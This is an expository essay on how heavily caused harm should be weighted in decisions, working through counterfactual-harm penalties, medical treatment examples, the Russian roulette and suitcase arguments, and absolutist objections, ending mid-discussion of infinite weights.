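# How heavily should caused harm count? Threshold deontology and the weight on harm in decision-making

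## What it means to put a weight on caused harm

Harm aversion is a preference for not making people worse off, in addition to the ordinary preference for good results. The medical maxim "first, do no harm" expresses this preference. Researchers in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with what would happen under different actions, represent it as a numerical penalty added to every unit of harm that a decision causes. A decision-maker with a large penalty accepts a risk of hurting someone only for a much larger expected benefit. With no penalty, a death that the decision-maker causes counts the same as any other death. Nobody has established how large the penalty ought to be. Moral philosophers have long worked on the closely related question of when, if ever, enough is at stake to justify harming an innocent person, and they have not settled on a figure either.

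The penalty owes much of its current mathematical form to *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022), which begins with a disease that kills half of the people who go without treatment. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom survive anyway, so 80% survive in all. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Although the survival rates are the same, Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1. They offer this as a shared intuition, without data, but the preference is easy to explain, because treatment 2 kills some people who would have recovered on their own and treatment 1 kills no one.

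### Potential outcomes and the default action

To count the people whom treatment 2 kills, we have to compare what happened to each patient with what would have happened to the same patient under a different choice. In statistics, a patient's potential outcomes are what would happen to that patient under each available action. A doctor sees only one of them, since the patient either gets the drug or does not. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) call this limitation by its usual name, the fundamental problem of causal inference, in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*.

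When survival is all that matters and there are two options, every patient belongs to one of four types, and the analysis in Strzalecki (2026), *Hippocratic utility and Status Quo Bias*, starts from the same sorting. Richens and colleagues fill in the types with a small model. Half of all patients are robust and recover without help. Independently of that, 40% are resistant to treatment 1 and 20% have an unforeseeable allergy to treatment 2. A patient on treatment 1 survives if robust or not resistant, and a patient on treatment 2 survives if not allergic. Multiplying the probabilities gives these shares:

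| Patients who… | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| live with or without the treatment | 50% | 40% |
| live only because of the treatment | 30% | 40% |
| die only because of the treatment | 0% | 10% |
| die with or without the treatment | 20% | 10% |

The 10% in the third row is based on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. A randomised trial measures how many patients survive in each group, but not how any one patient would have fared in the other group. Treatment 2 would kill nobody who would otherwise have lived if no allergic patient were robust, and 20% of patients if all of them were, but the trial results would be the same. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the tightest bounds the data allow on the share of people a change makes worse off, and points out that a change with an average effect of zero may still hurt a sizeable group.

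Harm is also measured against a default action, the alternative that serves as the baseline, often "do nothing" or standard care. Somebody has to choose this default, and the same conduct can count as harmful or harmless depending on the choice. Richens and colleagues describe a bystander with no duty of care who does not treat a patient, and the patient dies. The natural default here is not to treat, so the caused harm is zero, though the failure to help may still be reprehensible. If a doctor whose clinical guidelines require treatment 1 also does nothing, the default is treatment 1, and withholding it has an expected harm of 0.3, because it would have saved 30% of such patients. In *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions*, Scauda, Freidling and Zhao (2026) likewise hold that harm is inherently relative, and measure it against whatever policy is already in use.

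### From harm and benefit to a decision rule

Caused harm is how much worse off someone is after an action than they would have been under the default action, and zero if they are no worse off. Benefit is the mirror image. Write U(a) for a person's utility, meaning how well off they are, under action a, and U(a₀) for the same person's utility under the default:

harm = max{0, U(a₀) − U(a)}

benefit = max{0, U(a) − U(a₀)}

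Philosophers call the idea behind these formulas the counterfactual comparative account of harm. Adam Wingårdh (2026), who criticizes such accounts in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm*, notes that they are dominant. The technical literature also contains rival accounts. In *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) use a different causal definition, under which treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%.

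For a patient who has received the treatment, U(a₀) is unknown. Richens and colleagues therefore average over what might have happened, given what did happen. If y is the outcome that occurred and y* stands for each outcome that the default might have produced, then

h(a, y) = Σ P(Y₀ = y* | a, y) × max{0, U(a₀, y*) − U(a, y)}

where the sum runs over all values of y* and Y₀ is the patient's outcome under the default. Count survival as 1 and death as 0. A patient who died after treatment 2 had an even chance of being robust, so the harm in that case is 0.5. A patient who survived suffered no harm. Since 20% of patients on treatment 2 die, the expected harm before anyone takes the drug is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, which agrees with the table. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, later applied the same measure to an AI system's own model of the world,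 so that the expected harm is the harm the system itself predicts.

Subtracting harm from benefit makes the two maxima disappear, because for any number d, max{0, d} − max{0, −d} = d. What remains is the plain difference in utility. It holds for each person and so also on average:

E[benefit] − E[harm] = E[U(a)] − E[U(a₀)]

For treatment 1 the equation is 0.3 − 0 = 0.8 − 0.5, and for treatment 2 it is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.8 − 0.5. An ordinary maximiser of expected utility is indifferent between the treatments because it gives benefit and harm equal weight, so adding ten percentage points to both leaves an action's value unchanged.

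Richens and colleagues break the tie by changing what the decision-maker maximises. Harm-penalised utility is ordinary utility minus λ times caused harm:

V = U − λ × harm

They call λ the harm aversion. At λ = 0, there is no extra penalty for harm. A negative λ would describe someone who gives up utility to cause more harm. Koch and colleagues would call V a counterfactual utility because its value depends on what would have happened under the alternative as well as on what did happen. A standard utility depends only on the action and its actual result.

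To turn the penalty into a rule, compare an action with the default. The default causes no harm relative to itself and keeps its ordinary utility. The action's advantage is therefore

E[V(a)] − E[V(a₀)] = E[U(a)] − E[U(a₀)] − λ × E[harm] = E[benefit] − (1 + λ) × E[harm]

and a harm-averse decision-maker prefers the action only if

E[benefit] > w × E[harm], with w = 1 + λ.

The harm weight w is the number of units of expected benefit needed to justify one unit of expected harm. In the formula w = 1 + λ, the 1 is the ordinary loss that anyone would count, and λ is the extra weight on caused harm.

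Notation varies between papers. Strzalecki uses λ for what this report calls w, so when he reports that Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl insist on λ = 1 for policymakers, he means no extra penalty. Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, halve the value of a life saved, which is equivalent to doubling the weight on a death caused, so w = 2. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn require the probability of benefit to exceed three times the probability of harm, which in this report's notation is w = 3 and λ = 2.

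### Working the example to the end

Suppose treatment 2 is the only drug available. Its harm-penalised utility is 0.8 − 0.1λ, against 0.5 for doing nothing. The two are equal at λ = 3, where w = 4 equals the ratio of expected benefit to expected harm, 0.4 to 0.1. If λ is higher, the decision-maker leaves the patient untreated. In a group of 100 patients, 50 die without treatment and 20 die with it, including 10 who would have lived without the drug. A decision-maker with λ = 4 withholds the drug to avoid killing those 10, and so lets 40 people die whom it would have saved. Treatment 1 has zero expected harm, so the decision-maker would choose it over no treatment at any λ.

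The size of λ also matters when both drugs are available. If treatment 1 were still harmless but had a survival rate below 80%, the harm-averse decision-maker would still prefer it to treatment 2 as long as its survival rate was above 0.8 − 0.1λ. This cutoff is 70% at λ = 1 and 60% at λ = 2, falling by ten percentage points for each unit of λ.

The doctors' preference that motivated the penalty doesn't determine how large λ should be. With equal survival rates, any λ above zero is enough to favour treatment 1. The general result that Richens and colleagues prove also holds for any positive λ. They call an action strictly harmful if some other action does at least as well in expected utility while causing less expected harm, and they show that maximising harm-penalised utility never leads to such an action. This is a good argument for having a penalty, but it doesn't help us decide whether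 λ should be 0.01 or 100.

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, rearrange the rule to make it useful when the exact probability of harm is unknown. For λ above zero, treatment is justified only if the probability of harm is below the treatment's average effect divided by λ. They then define λ*, the largest harm aversion at which treatment is still justified, as the average effect divided by the highest probability of harm consistent with the evidence. With the full model of treatment 2, λ* is 0.3/0.1 = 3. A doctor who has only the trial results must allow for a probability of harm of up to 20%, so λ* falls to 1.5. For λ between 1.5 and 3, treatment is justified under the full model, but the trial results alone cannot establish whether it is.

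In a second example, which Scauda and colleagues take from Mueller and Pearl, the rule can lead to different decisions for women and men. A drug reduces deaths by 28 percentage points in both groups. Among women it saves 28% and harms nobody, while among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would have survived without it. λ* therefore has no upper limit for women, and for men it is 0.28/0.21, or about 1.33. Someone who adopts w = 3 would give the drug to women and withhold it from men, and 28 more of every 100 men would die than if they had been treated.

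Scauda and colleagues do not use a weight themselves. They maximise the average outcome under a cap on worst-case expected harm, because they think a policy for a whole population will almost inevitably hurt someone. Using a cap does not remove the choice involved in setting λ.

With two options, the best policy ranks groups of patients by average gain divided by worst-case harm and treats them in that order until the cap binds. That ratio is λ* again, so setting the cap also sets λ to the ratio at which treatment stops.

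### Harm aversion is different from risk aversion

The standard way to model caution in economics is to subtract from the expected result a multiple of its variance, a measure of how widely results scatter around their average. This penalises variation whatever its cause. For an outcome that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the variance is p(1 − p). Both treatments have a variance of 0.16, so a risk-averse doctor is indifferent between them. Giving no treatment has a variance of 0.25, and the risk-averse doctor prefers either drug to it, however strong the aversion. A harm-averse doctor with λ above 3 prefers giving no treatment to giving treatment 2, despite the more uncertain result, because deaths among untreated patients are caused by the disease. Richens and colleagues find a similar difference in an investment example, where a risk-averse assistant would rather cancel its client's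 investment than accept a certain gain.

A penalty on caused harm requires a causal model, which brings uncertainty about potential outcomes. Penalizing a death after treatment 2 more than a death after treatment 1 can have the same effect, but only while the facts about the drugs stay the same. Richens and colleagues prove that maximizing any objective that depends only on the action, its circumstances and the actual outcome will lead to strictly harmful actions after some change in how outcomes come about. The proof needs only a mild condition, roughly that the person's utility depends on the outcome and not on the choice of action alone.

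### Doing, allowing and moral constraints

The moral theory behind the penalty starts from the distinction between doing harm, such as pushing someone into a river, and allowing it, such as failing to pull them out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025), if the distinction has no moral weight, nobody should object to bombing innocent civilians where that would minimise the total number of deaths in a war, and there should be an outcry at our failure to prevent the deaths of millions of children from malnutrition and disease. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, hold that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and almost all of their opponents disagree. Philosophers also dispute what counts as doing. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing* (Woollard, 2024) examines several rival analyses, including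 Philippa Foot's in terms of sequences, Warren Quinn's in terms of action and inaction, and the counterfactual tests of Shelly Kagan and Jonathan Bennett. The formula for caused harm avoids that dispute by requiring a default action, but its results do not always match the ordinary distinction. The doctor who withholds a required treatment causes harm according to the formula, though in ordinary terms the doctor has let the patient die.

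Philosophers who accept the distinction often express it as a constraint, a moral prohibition on an act such as killing an innocent person that holds even when the act would produce more good. A small improvement in the ratio of patients saved to patients killed can make a treatment permissible under a weight, but not under a constraint. At λ = 4, for example, the rule forbids treatment 2 but would permit a drug that saved 51 patients for every 10 it killed.

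### What a calibration would have to supply

Putting a weight on harm first requires choosing a number, λ, and the values in use differ widely. Dawid and Senn use λ = 2. Richens and colleagues try λ = 10 and λ = 100 when choosing a drug dose, arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. Either value would rule out treatment 2 by a wide margin. Yet an appendix to the same paper says that treatment 2 may be morally preferable if treatment 1 is unavailable, which under the paper's own rule requires λ below 3. The two positions are compatible only if the right λ for a death differs from the right λ for a worsening of symptoms.

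Any particular weight therefore needs a reason. Strzalecki mentions a legal one, which is that a family may find it easier to sue when a patient dies after treatment than when a patient dies without it. If that is the reason, the weight should rise with the cost of a lawsuit relative to the moral value of a life saved, and a hospital could estimate it. An ethical objection to causing death provides no such estimate, and there is no reason to expect the legal and ethical reasons to justify the same weight.

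A calibration also has to state which cases it covers. Koch and colleagues observe that a utility function that is reasonable in one setting may be nonsensical in another, and that two people in the same setting may reasonably adopt different ones. The choice of causal model also matters, and Watson and Beckers point out that λ = 2 came from models in which each patient's response to a drug is fixed in advance. If responses depend partly on chance, some patients will count as harmed through chance alone, even when the drug improves everyone's odds, and the same λ becomes more demanding than its users intended.

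## The view that caused harm deserves no extra weight

The simplest proposal is a penalty of zero, which means w = 1. A doctor then only needs to know how many patients recover with each treatment, and can ignore which of them would have recovered anyway.

Dawid and Senn (2023) give the main argument for this view in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*. Suppose a doctor knows how often similar patients recover with and without a treatment, and always picks the option with the higher rate. No other rule that uses the same information leads to more recoveries. When a doctor who gives caused harm extra weight chooses differently, fewer patients recover, and Dawid and Senn "find it hard to construe this as ethical". Their own weight is 1, and the weight of 3 in their paper is an example of what they oppose.

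### The dominated drug

In Strzalecki's example, an old drug, the default, saves 10% of patients with some disease, and a new one saves 20%. The old drug is dominated, meaning that the new one offers a better chance of the only outcome that matters here, but a high enough weight on harm keeps the old drug in use.

To see why, let h be the share of patients who survive on the old drug but would die on the new one. The other survivors of the old drug, 10% − h, survive on either. The new drug saves 20% in all, so 20% − (10% − h) = 10% + h of patients survive only because of the switch. A decision-maker adopts the new drug only if

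10% + h > w × h, or equivalently w < 1 + 10%/h.

If h is zero, the new drug wins at any weight, but if h is above zero, the old drug wins at a high enough weight. A trial does not reveal h, but h cannot exceed 10%, so the new drug wins at any weight below 2. If survival on one drug is independent of survival on the other, h is 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% and the benefit is 0.9 × 0.2 = 18%, so the old drug wins once w exceeds 18/8 = 2.25. With w = 3, a hospital with 1,000 patients would keep the old drug to avoid killing 80 of them, and would lose 180 others whom the new drug would have saved.

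For independent outcomes there is a convenient general formula. Let p be the probability of death under the default and q the probability of death under the alternative. The benefit is p(1 − q), the harm is q(1 − p), and their ratio is

[p/(1 − p)] / [q/(1 − q)],

which is the odds of death under the default divided by the odds under the alternative. In Strzalecki's example the odds fall from 9 to 4, and 9/4 = 2.25. Someone with w = 2 therefore accepts a new treatment only if it more than halves the odds of death. A drug that cut mortality from 10% to 6% would not qualify.

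Strzalecki reports that supporters of a higher weight intend to weigh some deaths more heavily than others, and think there are good ethical reasons for it. The old drug is dominated only if survival is all that matters, which they deny. So the example doesn't refute them, but it does show that they have to accept a net loss of 100 lives in every 1,000. Strzalecki doesn't dispute their ethical motive. His main complaint is that the verdict depends on which drug happened to come first.

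### The dispute over personalised treatment

Dawid and Senn wrote their paper against the computer scientist Judea Pearl and his collaborators. In *Personalized Decision Making* (2022), Scott Mueller and Pearl ask how an individual patient would react with and without a treatment. Ideally, a doctor would treat only the patients who need the treatment to recover, and never those it would harm. Beckers and colleagues read Mueller and Pearl as taking "first, do no harm" to mean that the probability of harm deserves more weight than the probability of benefit.

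The drug discussed earlier saves 49% of men and kills 21% who would have survived without it. Those figures come from combining a trial with records of men who chose for themselves whether to take it. In the trial, 49% of the men on the drug survived, compared with 21% of the others. In the records, 70% of men took the drug, and the survival rate was 70% among both those who took it and those who declined. The two sources are consistent only if men who want the drug survive 70% of the time with it and never without it, while men who don't want it survive 70% of the time without it and never with it.

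A doctor who treats every man therefore saves 49 in 100, and a doctor with w = 3, who treats none, saves 21. But a doctor who asks each man what he wants, and does it, saves 70. Dawid and Senn argue more generally that, in the rare cases where such data fix the probability of harm exactly, knowing the patient's wish lets a doctor predict with certainty how at least one of the options would turn out. That knowledge is better used to choose the treatment than to calculate a probability of harm and then argue about the weight.

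They also doubt that anyone will have such data, because combining the sources assumes that the men in the trial resemble the men in the records. TARGET, an arthritis study, had two nearly identical parts, but the patients in them differed from the start, and even patients on the same drug had different results in the two parts.

In one of Dawid and Senn's examples, the trial results are the same but the records differ, and the probability of harm lies between 0 and 12%. They suggest that weighing harm against benefit could again lead a doctor to withhold the drug. Watson and Beckers point out that it could not at w = 3, because even if the probability of harm is 12%, the probability of benefit is 40%, which is more than three times as high.

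Aaron Sarvet and Mats Stensrud share many of Dawid and Senn's doubts. Their *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine* (2023) contrasts two patients. One has a standard utility and calls a treatment harmful if it lowers expected utility. The other has a utility that also depends on what would have happened otherwise. Koch and colleagues quote Sarvet and Stensrud's complaint that using the counterfactual approach in public policy "coerces conformity to an unverifiable metaphysics", because there is no direct evidence that the four types of patient exist.

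When Mueller and Pearl objected, Sarvet and Stensrud replied in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that the two approaches always agree about whether a treatment is harmful. For the male patients, for example, an analysis of potential outcomes finds that the drug kills some men who would have lived, and an ordinary comparison of survival rates finds that it is worse for men who don't want it. But agreeing that a treatment is harmful does not settle how much the harm should count.

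### Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil replace the drugs with guns. A player has to pull a trigger once. The player's current gun kills with probability 1/6, and the alternative kills with probability 1/7. If the two outcomes are independent, the possibilities are:

| If the player swaps guns… | Probability |
|---|---|
| the player lives, and would have lived anyway | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 |
| the swap saves the player | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 |
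| the swap kills the player | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 |
| the player dies, and would have died anyway | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 |

At w = 2, the player keeps the more dangerous gun because the weighted harm of swapping, 2 × 5/42 = 10/42, exceeds the benefit of 6/42. On Gelman and Mikhaeil's scale, the swap is worth 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21. By the formula for odds, any weight above 6/5 leads to the same choice. A player with w = 2 would turn down every gun with more than a 1 in 11 chance of killing.

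This case is harder for supporters of a high weight than the case of the two drugs. Before the cylinder spins, nothing distinguishes the players whom the swap would kill from those it would save. With the drugs, someone might feel that the new drug wrongs the people whose bodies can't tolerate it.

Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest treating the potential outcomes as stochastic, so that a player has a chance of survival with each gun instead of a fixed outcome. The player's utility is then 5/6 with the old gun and 6/7 with the new one. The swap benefits every player by 1/42 and harms no one, so the safer gun is the better choice at any weight on harm. They don't conclude that the weight must always be 1.

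They contrast this with a snakebite that is fatal without an antidote. The current antidote fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and the new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The doctor can't test for either. The probabilities are the same as in Russian roulette, but here Gelman and Mikhaeil treat the outcomes as fixed by who the patients are, so a weight of 2 favours the current antidote.

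A third example falls between these two. A company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could arrange to lose those whose number is divisible by 7 instead. Each customer's outcome is fixed in advance, but the basis is so arbitrary that Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat it as chance. Their remedy therefore requires a judgement about which differences between people matter. It would also be hard to justify to the snakebite patient, who doesn't know their genes and faces the same chances of death, 1/6 and 1/7, as the player.

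Koch and colleagues raise a technical objection, which is that the remedy depends on how one writes down the preference. Let y₀ and y₁ be 1 if the player survives with the old and the new gun respectively, and 0 otherwise. "Half a point if the swap saves the player, minus one if it kills" is the same as

0.5 × (1 − y₀) × y₁ − y₀ × (1 − y₁).

Putting the survival chances 5/6 and 6/7 into this formula gives −1/21 again, which favours the dangerous gun. This version and Gelman and Mikhaeil's agree whenever the outcomes are certain, so we can't use the original preference to decide which is right. Koch and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, a decision-maker who adopts the remedy for a choice between two options will make the same choices as someone with an ordinary utility function. In Russian roulette, that means comparing survival rates, as anyone with w = 1 would.

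### Three tuberculosis treatments

Outcomes between life and death create a further difficulty. Sawant and Stensrud (2025) demonstrate it with an invented example in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*. They rank six outcomes for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from death (1) to a cure without side effects (6), and compare three options.

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
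| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to weak antibiotics (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

Their doctor compares two options at a time, and switches if the new one is at least as likely to help the patient as to harm them. If the outcomes are independent, strong antibiotics give a better result than no treatment with probability 7/12, weak antibiotics give a better result than strong ones with probability 7/12, and no treatment gives a better result than weak antibiotics with probability 25/36. So the doctor goes from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak antibiotics, then back to no treatment. The doctor makes the same switches even if the outcomes are not independent, because these probabilities are always at least 1/2, 1/2 and 2/3.

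The circle arises because the doctor counts how many patients each switch helps or harms, but ignores by how much. Sparing someone side effects counts the same as saving a life. Raising w, the weight on harm, does not solve the problem. With independent outcomes, the circle remains for any w up to 1.4, and above that a doctor who starts with no treatment never treats anyone.

Richens and colleagues' measure of harm takes the size of the loss into account, and it rules out the circle. At any weight of 1 or more, the doctor accepts only switches that raise average utility, so no series of them can lead back to the start. Sawant and Stensrud's example is a good reason to measure harm by its size, but it isn't a reason to prefer w = 1 to w = 3.

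Setting w = 1 also doesn't determine which treatment the doctor should choose. If the utilities are the ranks from 1 to 6, all three options average 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud try two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order. With utilities of 0, 3, 4, 5, 9 and 10, strong antibiotics rank first and giving no treatment ranks last. With 0, 1, 5, 8, 9 and 10, the ranking is reversed.

Koch and colleagues would instead avoid the circle by having the doctor evaluate all three options together, which gives each a single value and so produces a ranking. The drawback is that the order of two treatments can then depend on what the third is like, even when the patient can't have it.

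### Coherence and the size of the weight

Gelman and Mikhaeil regard the roulette result as a symptom of a general problem. They warn that any utility function that depends on what did not happen can lead to incoherent decisions. Their standard of coherence comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 set out the conditions under which a person's choices between gambles amount to maximising expected utility. In the version that Koch and colleagues use, there are four:

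- **Completeness:** the person can compare any two gambles.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B still does so after mixing each of them, in the same proportion, with a third gamble.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is better than B, and another mixture is worse.

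Koch and colleagues prove that a decision-maker who cares about caused harm can satisfy all four axioms. They describe each result of a gamble more fully, by listing the action and what would have happened to the person under every available action. "She took the drug and died, and would have lived without it" is then a different result from "she took the drug and died, and would have died anyway". Preferences over these fuller gambles satisfy the axioms exactly when they maximise the expected value of some counterfactual utility. The violations that critics found appear only if we describe each result by the actual outcome alone.

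Getting from there to an ordinary utility function takes a fifth axiom, which Koch and colleagues call the irrelevance of counterfactual outcomes. It requires a decision-maker to be indifferent between two situations if the action and the chances of each actual outcome are the same, whatever would have happened under other actions. Anyone who gives caused harm extra weight rejects this axiom. Supporters of w = 1 therefore can't use the four standard axioms to show that their opponents are irrational. They have to argue for the fifth, which is very close to the conclusion they want.

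The theorem barely constrains the size of w. It applies to weights of 1.01, 3 and 1,000, and even to a weight of 0.5, with which a doctor would count the deaths they cause for less than the deaths they prevent. It excludes only an infinite weight, which violates continuity because no benefit could then make up for even the smallest chance of causing a death. Koch and colleagues also show that the utility function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Someone with settled preferences over the fuller gambles therefore has one definite weight, but the theorem doesn't establish whether that weight is a good one.

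Koch and colleagues also argue that the roulette result looks absurd only because of the setting. In their example, a judge can release an arrestee before trial or impose cash bail, which may lead to detention. Without bail, 5/6 of arrestees avoid rearrest, and with it 6/7 do. If the outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 14% of cases and causes one in 12%. A judge who thinks that state coercion needs a strong justification might reasonably choose release, which corresponds to keeping the more dangerous gun.

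The judge's choice is reasonable, but it does not require extra weight on caused harm. Detention burdens everyone detained, not only the 12%. A judge with w = 1 who counts that burden as a fixed penalty on imposing bail will also choose release, as long as the burden is more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest. Koch and colleagues themselves mention that an ordinary utility function with a large enough penalty for switching would favour the dangerous gun.

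### The victim's point of view

If coherence doesn't settle the weight, the case for w = 1 must be moral. One argument starts with the people the extra weight is supposed to protect. Imagine a patient who will die tonight, either from a reaction to a drug or from the disease it treats. The two deaths are equally painful, so the patient has no reason to prefer dying of the disease. Yet a doctor with w = 4 would let three patients die of the disease to avoid killing one with the drug. If the difference matters that much, it should matter to someone. It doesn't matter to the patient, and it is hard to see what interest of the doctor's could justify the extra deaths.

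The usual reply is that people can have a claim against an action that does not make them worse off. A stranger who lets himself into a house, sits in the kitchen for an hour and leaves without a trace has wronged the owner, even though the owner has lost nothing. Similarly, a patient may have a stronger claim against a doctor who poisons them than against one who fails to save them. This reply is fair, but it gives no reason why the claim is stronger. Adding that patients care about being victims of a wrong would be circular, since the question was why killing is the greater wrong. The reply also does not show how many lives the stronger claim is worth.

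Practical reasons also support a higher weight. If people could excuse killing by pointing to an emergency, some would create emergencies. Someone who fails to help also leaves others the chance to step in, unlike someone who kills. These reasons don't require the victim to care how they die, so the argument doesn't refute them. They could justify a weight above 1 as a working rule, but the right weight would depend on facts such as how often people create emergencies, and it would return to 1 where these reasons don't apply.

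The argument also assumes that patients are indifferent to the cause of their death, and some may not be. A man might dread dying of a drug he chose to take more than dying of his disease. According to Strzalecki, Mueller and Pearl insist on w = 1 for a policymaker but allow an individual to have a higher weight. This concedes a great deal, because drug approvals, clinical guidelines and hospital rules are all policies. It also turns the weight into a fact about the patient, which a doctor would learn by asking. If all the men in Mueller and Pearl's example had w = 3 and refused the drug, only 21 in 100 would survive, and a policymaker who respected their refusals would still have reason to regret them.

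Deontologists, who accept moral constraints, face a similar split between the person acting and everyone else. Some allow onlookers to hope that a person will break a constraint when this would save more lives. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it* calls this position "quiet deontology" and objects that such a morality has no point if everyone should want other people to ignore it. A doctor with w = 4 is in this situation if the patients, the other doctors and the health minister all hope the doctor will act as if w were 1.

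### People in suitcases

Kacper Kowalczyk's paper *People in Suitcases* considers how potential victims would vote on causing one death to prevent two. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) summarises the paper in *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases*. A runaway trolley is about to kill two people. Pushing a third person off a footbridge would stop it but kill that person. Most deontologists say that pushing is wrong. Now suppose that all three people are in closed suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing reduces each person's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3, so all three would vote for it.

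In terms of the harm weight, this case is the same as the dominated drug. Compared with doing nothing, pushing gives each person an expected benefit of 2/3 and an expected harm of 1/3, so anyone who gives more than twice as much weight to harm as to benefit refuses to push.

A deontologist can agree to push when it is in everyone's interest beforehand. Kowalczyk objects that this leads to wasteful changes of mind. Suppose the suitcase on the bridge takes an hour to push, and after half an hour the person inside becomes visible. Pushing is then no longer in everyone's interest, so the deontologist stops. The person on the bridge is now mildly traumatised, and nobody is better off.

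Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem. In another version, the deontologist can push at 12:00, when the suitcases are closed, or at 13:00, when they are open. Pushing at 12:00 is worse for the survivors, who have to listen to an extra hour of screaming, but a deontologist who expects to refuse at 13:00 will push at 12:00. Sticking to the plan that was best for everyone at the outset would avoid this, but then the constraint would hardly ever apply. At some point in the past, nobody knew who would end up on which bridge, so a plan to push in every such case would have been in everyone's interest.

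It is also unclear how much the deontologist may know about the victim before pushing becomes wrong. The philosopher Caspar Hare imagines a red, fleshy ear sticking out of a crack in the suitcase.

The alternative is to refuse to push even when the suitcases are closed. Hare argues against this with a case involving three buttons, one for each person. Each button moves its person to the same position on a second track, where toppling whatever is on the bridge will stop a second trolley. Pressing A's button reduces A's risk of death from 2/3 to 1/3 and affects nobody else, so it seems clearly right to press it, and the same is true of B's and C's buttons. But pressing all three has the same effect as pushing the person off the bridge. A deontologist who approves of pressing each button but condemns the push therefore ranks the options in a circle.

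A fixed weight on caused harm avoids both problems. The ratio of benefit to harm is 2 whether or not anyone can see into the suitcases, so the decision-maker doesn't change their mind halfway through. One with a weight below 2 pushes in both cases, and one with a weight above 2 pushes in neither. The buttons don't lead in a circle either, because a decision-maker with a weight above 2 refuses to press even the first one. This refusal is consistent, but it means not halving one person's risk of death when the choice affects nobody else, which is harder to defend than refusing to push a stranger off a bridge.

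The strongest assumption in the argument is that all three people face the same risk. A commenter on *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases*, another posting of the same essay, suggests that in real life the people who are sacrificed may have been more likely to be sacrificed from the start, and so would not have agreed beforehand. Someone whose chance of being on the bridge is p dies with probability p if the decision-maker pushes, and with probability 1 − p otherwise, so anyone with p above 1/2 would vote against pushing. A patient whose family history makes a fatal reaction to a drug more likely than a cure has the same reason to object to a rule that gives the drug to everyone. If the doctor can identify such patients, w = 1 also favors treating them differently, because that saves more lives. If only the patients know, the vote is no longer unanimous, and a supporter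 of w = 1 has to explain why the majority's gain justifies the loss to the others.

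## The view that some harms may never be traded

If caused harm has only a finite weight, a large enough benefit will justify it. Absolutists hold that some acts are unjustified however large the benefit.

Nicholas Denyer, who defends this view, holds that an act that fits the description "dismembering a baby" is wrong whatever other descriptions it fits, including "saving a life". Nelson (2022), in *Absolutism, Utilitarianism and Agent-Relative Constraints*, also quotes Elizabeth Anscombe on anyone who thinks it an open question whether to have an innocent person executed: "I do not want to argue with him; he shows a corrupt mind." For Anscombe, even looking for the right weight to give the harm would be a mistake, because the act should never have been among the options.

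The usual reason for this view is that people are not resources. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007), one group of deontologists holds that nobody may use another person's body, labour or talents without consent, even to produce a good result. So a surgeon may not cut up a healthy patient to give organs to five dying ones, but a bystander may turn a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one. Turning the trolley would save the five even if nobody were on the other track, whereas the transplant requires the healthy patient's body. Both acts kill one person and save five, so a weight on caused harm cannot replace the ban on using people, because any weight heavy enough to forbid the transplant would also forbid turning the trolley.

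Denyer also considers someone who threatens to dismember a dozen babies unless you dismember one. An absolutist refuses, and critics find this odd, since refusing leads to twelve dismemberments instead of one. Nelson describes two ways of valuing something. People who value pleasure try to produce as much of it as they can, while people who value human life may instead honour it by feeding children and not killing them. Recognising both ways makes moral theory more complicated, but absolutists can reply that morality is complicated.

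These are good reasons not to weigh a killing like any other harm, but they don't show that the prohibition has no limit. Someone can refuse to use people as means when five lives are at stake and still make an exception to prevent a catastrophe, as many deontologists do. Absolutists need a further argument for their claim that moral norms have, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's words, "absolute force and not merely great weight".

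### Infinite weights

The obvious way to put absolutism into the decision rule is to make w infinite. Even a tiny chance of causing a death would then outweigh any benefit. This violates the continuity axiom, and it means the decision-maker would hardly ever depart from the default.

Few absolutists want to put an infinite weight on all caused harm. Many accept the doctrine of double effect, a Catholic idea that forbids intending a death but can allow causing one as a foreseen side effect of doing enough good. A doctor who prescribes treatment 2 doesn't intend to kill 10 of every 100 patients, so the doctrine may permit the prescription. An infinite weight would count those deaths as heavily as murder.

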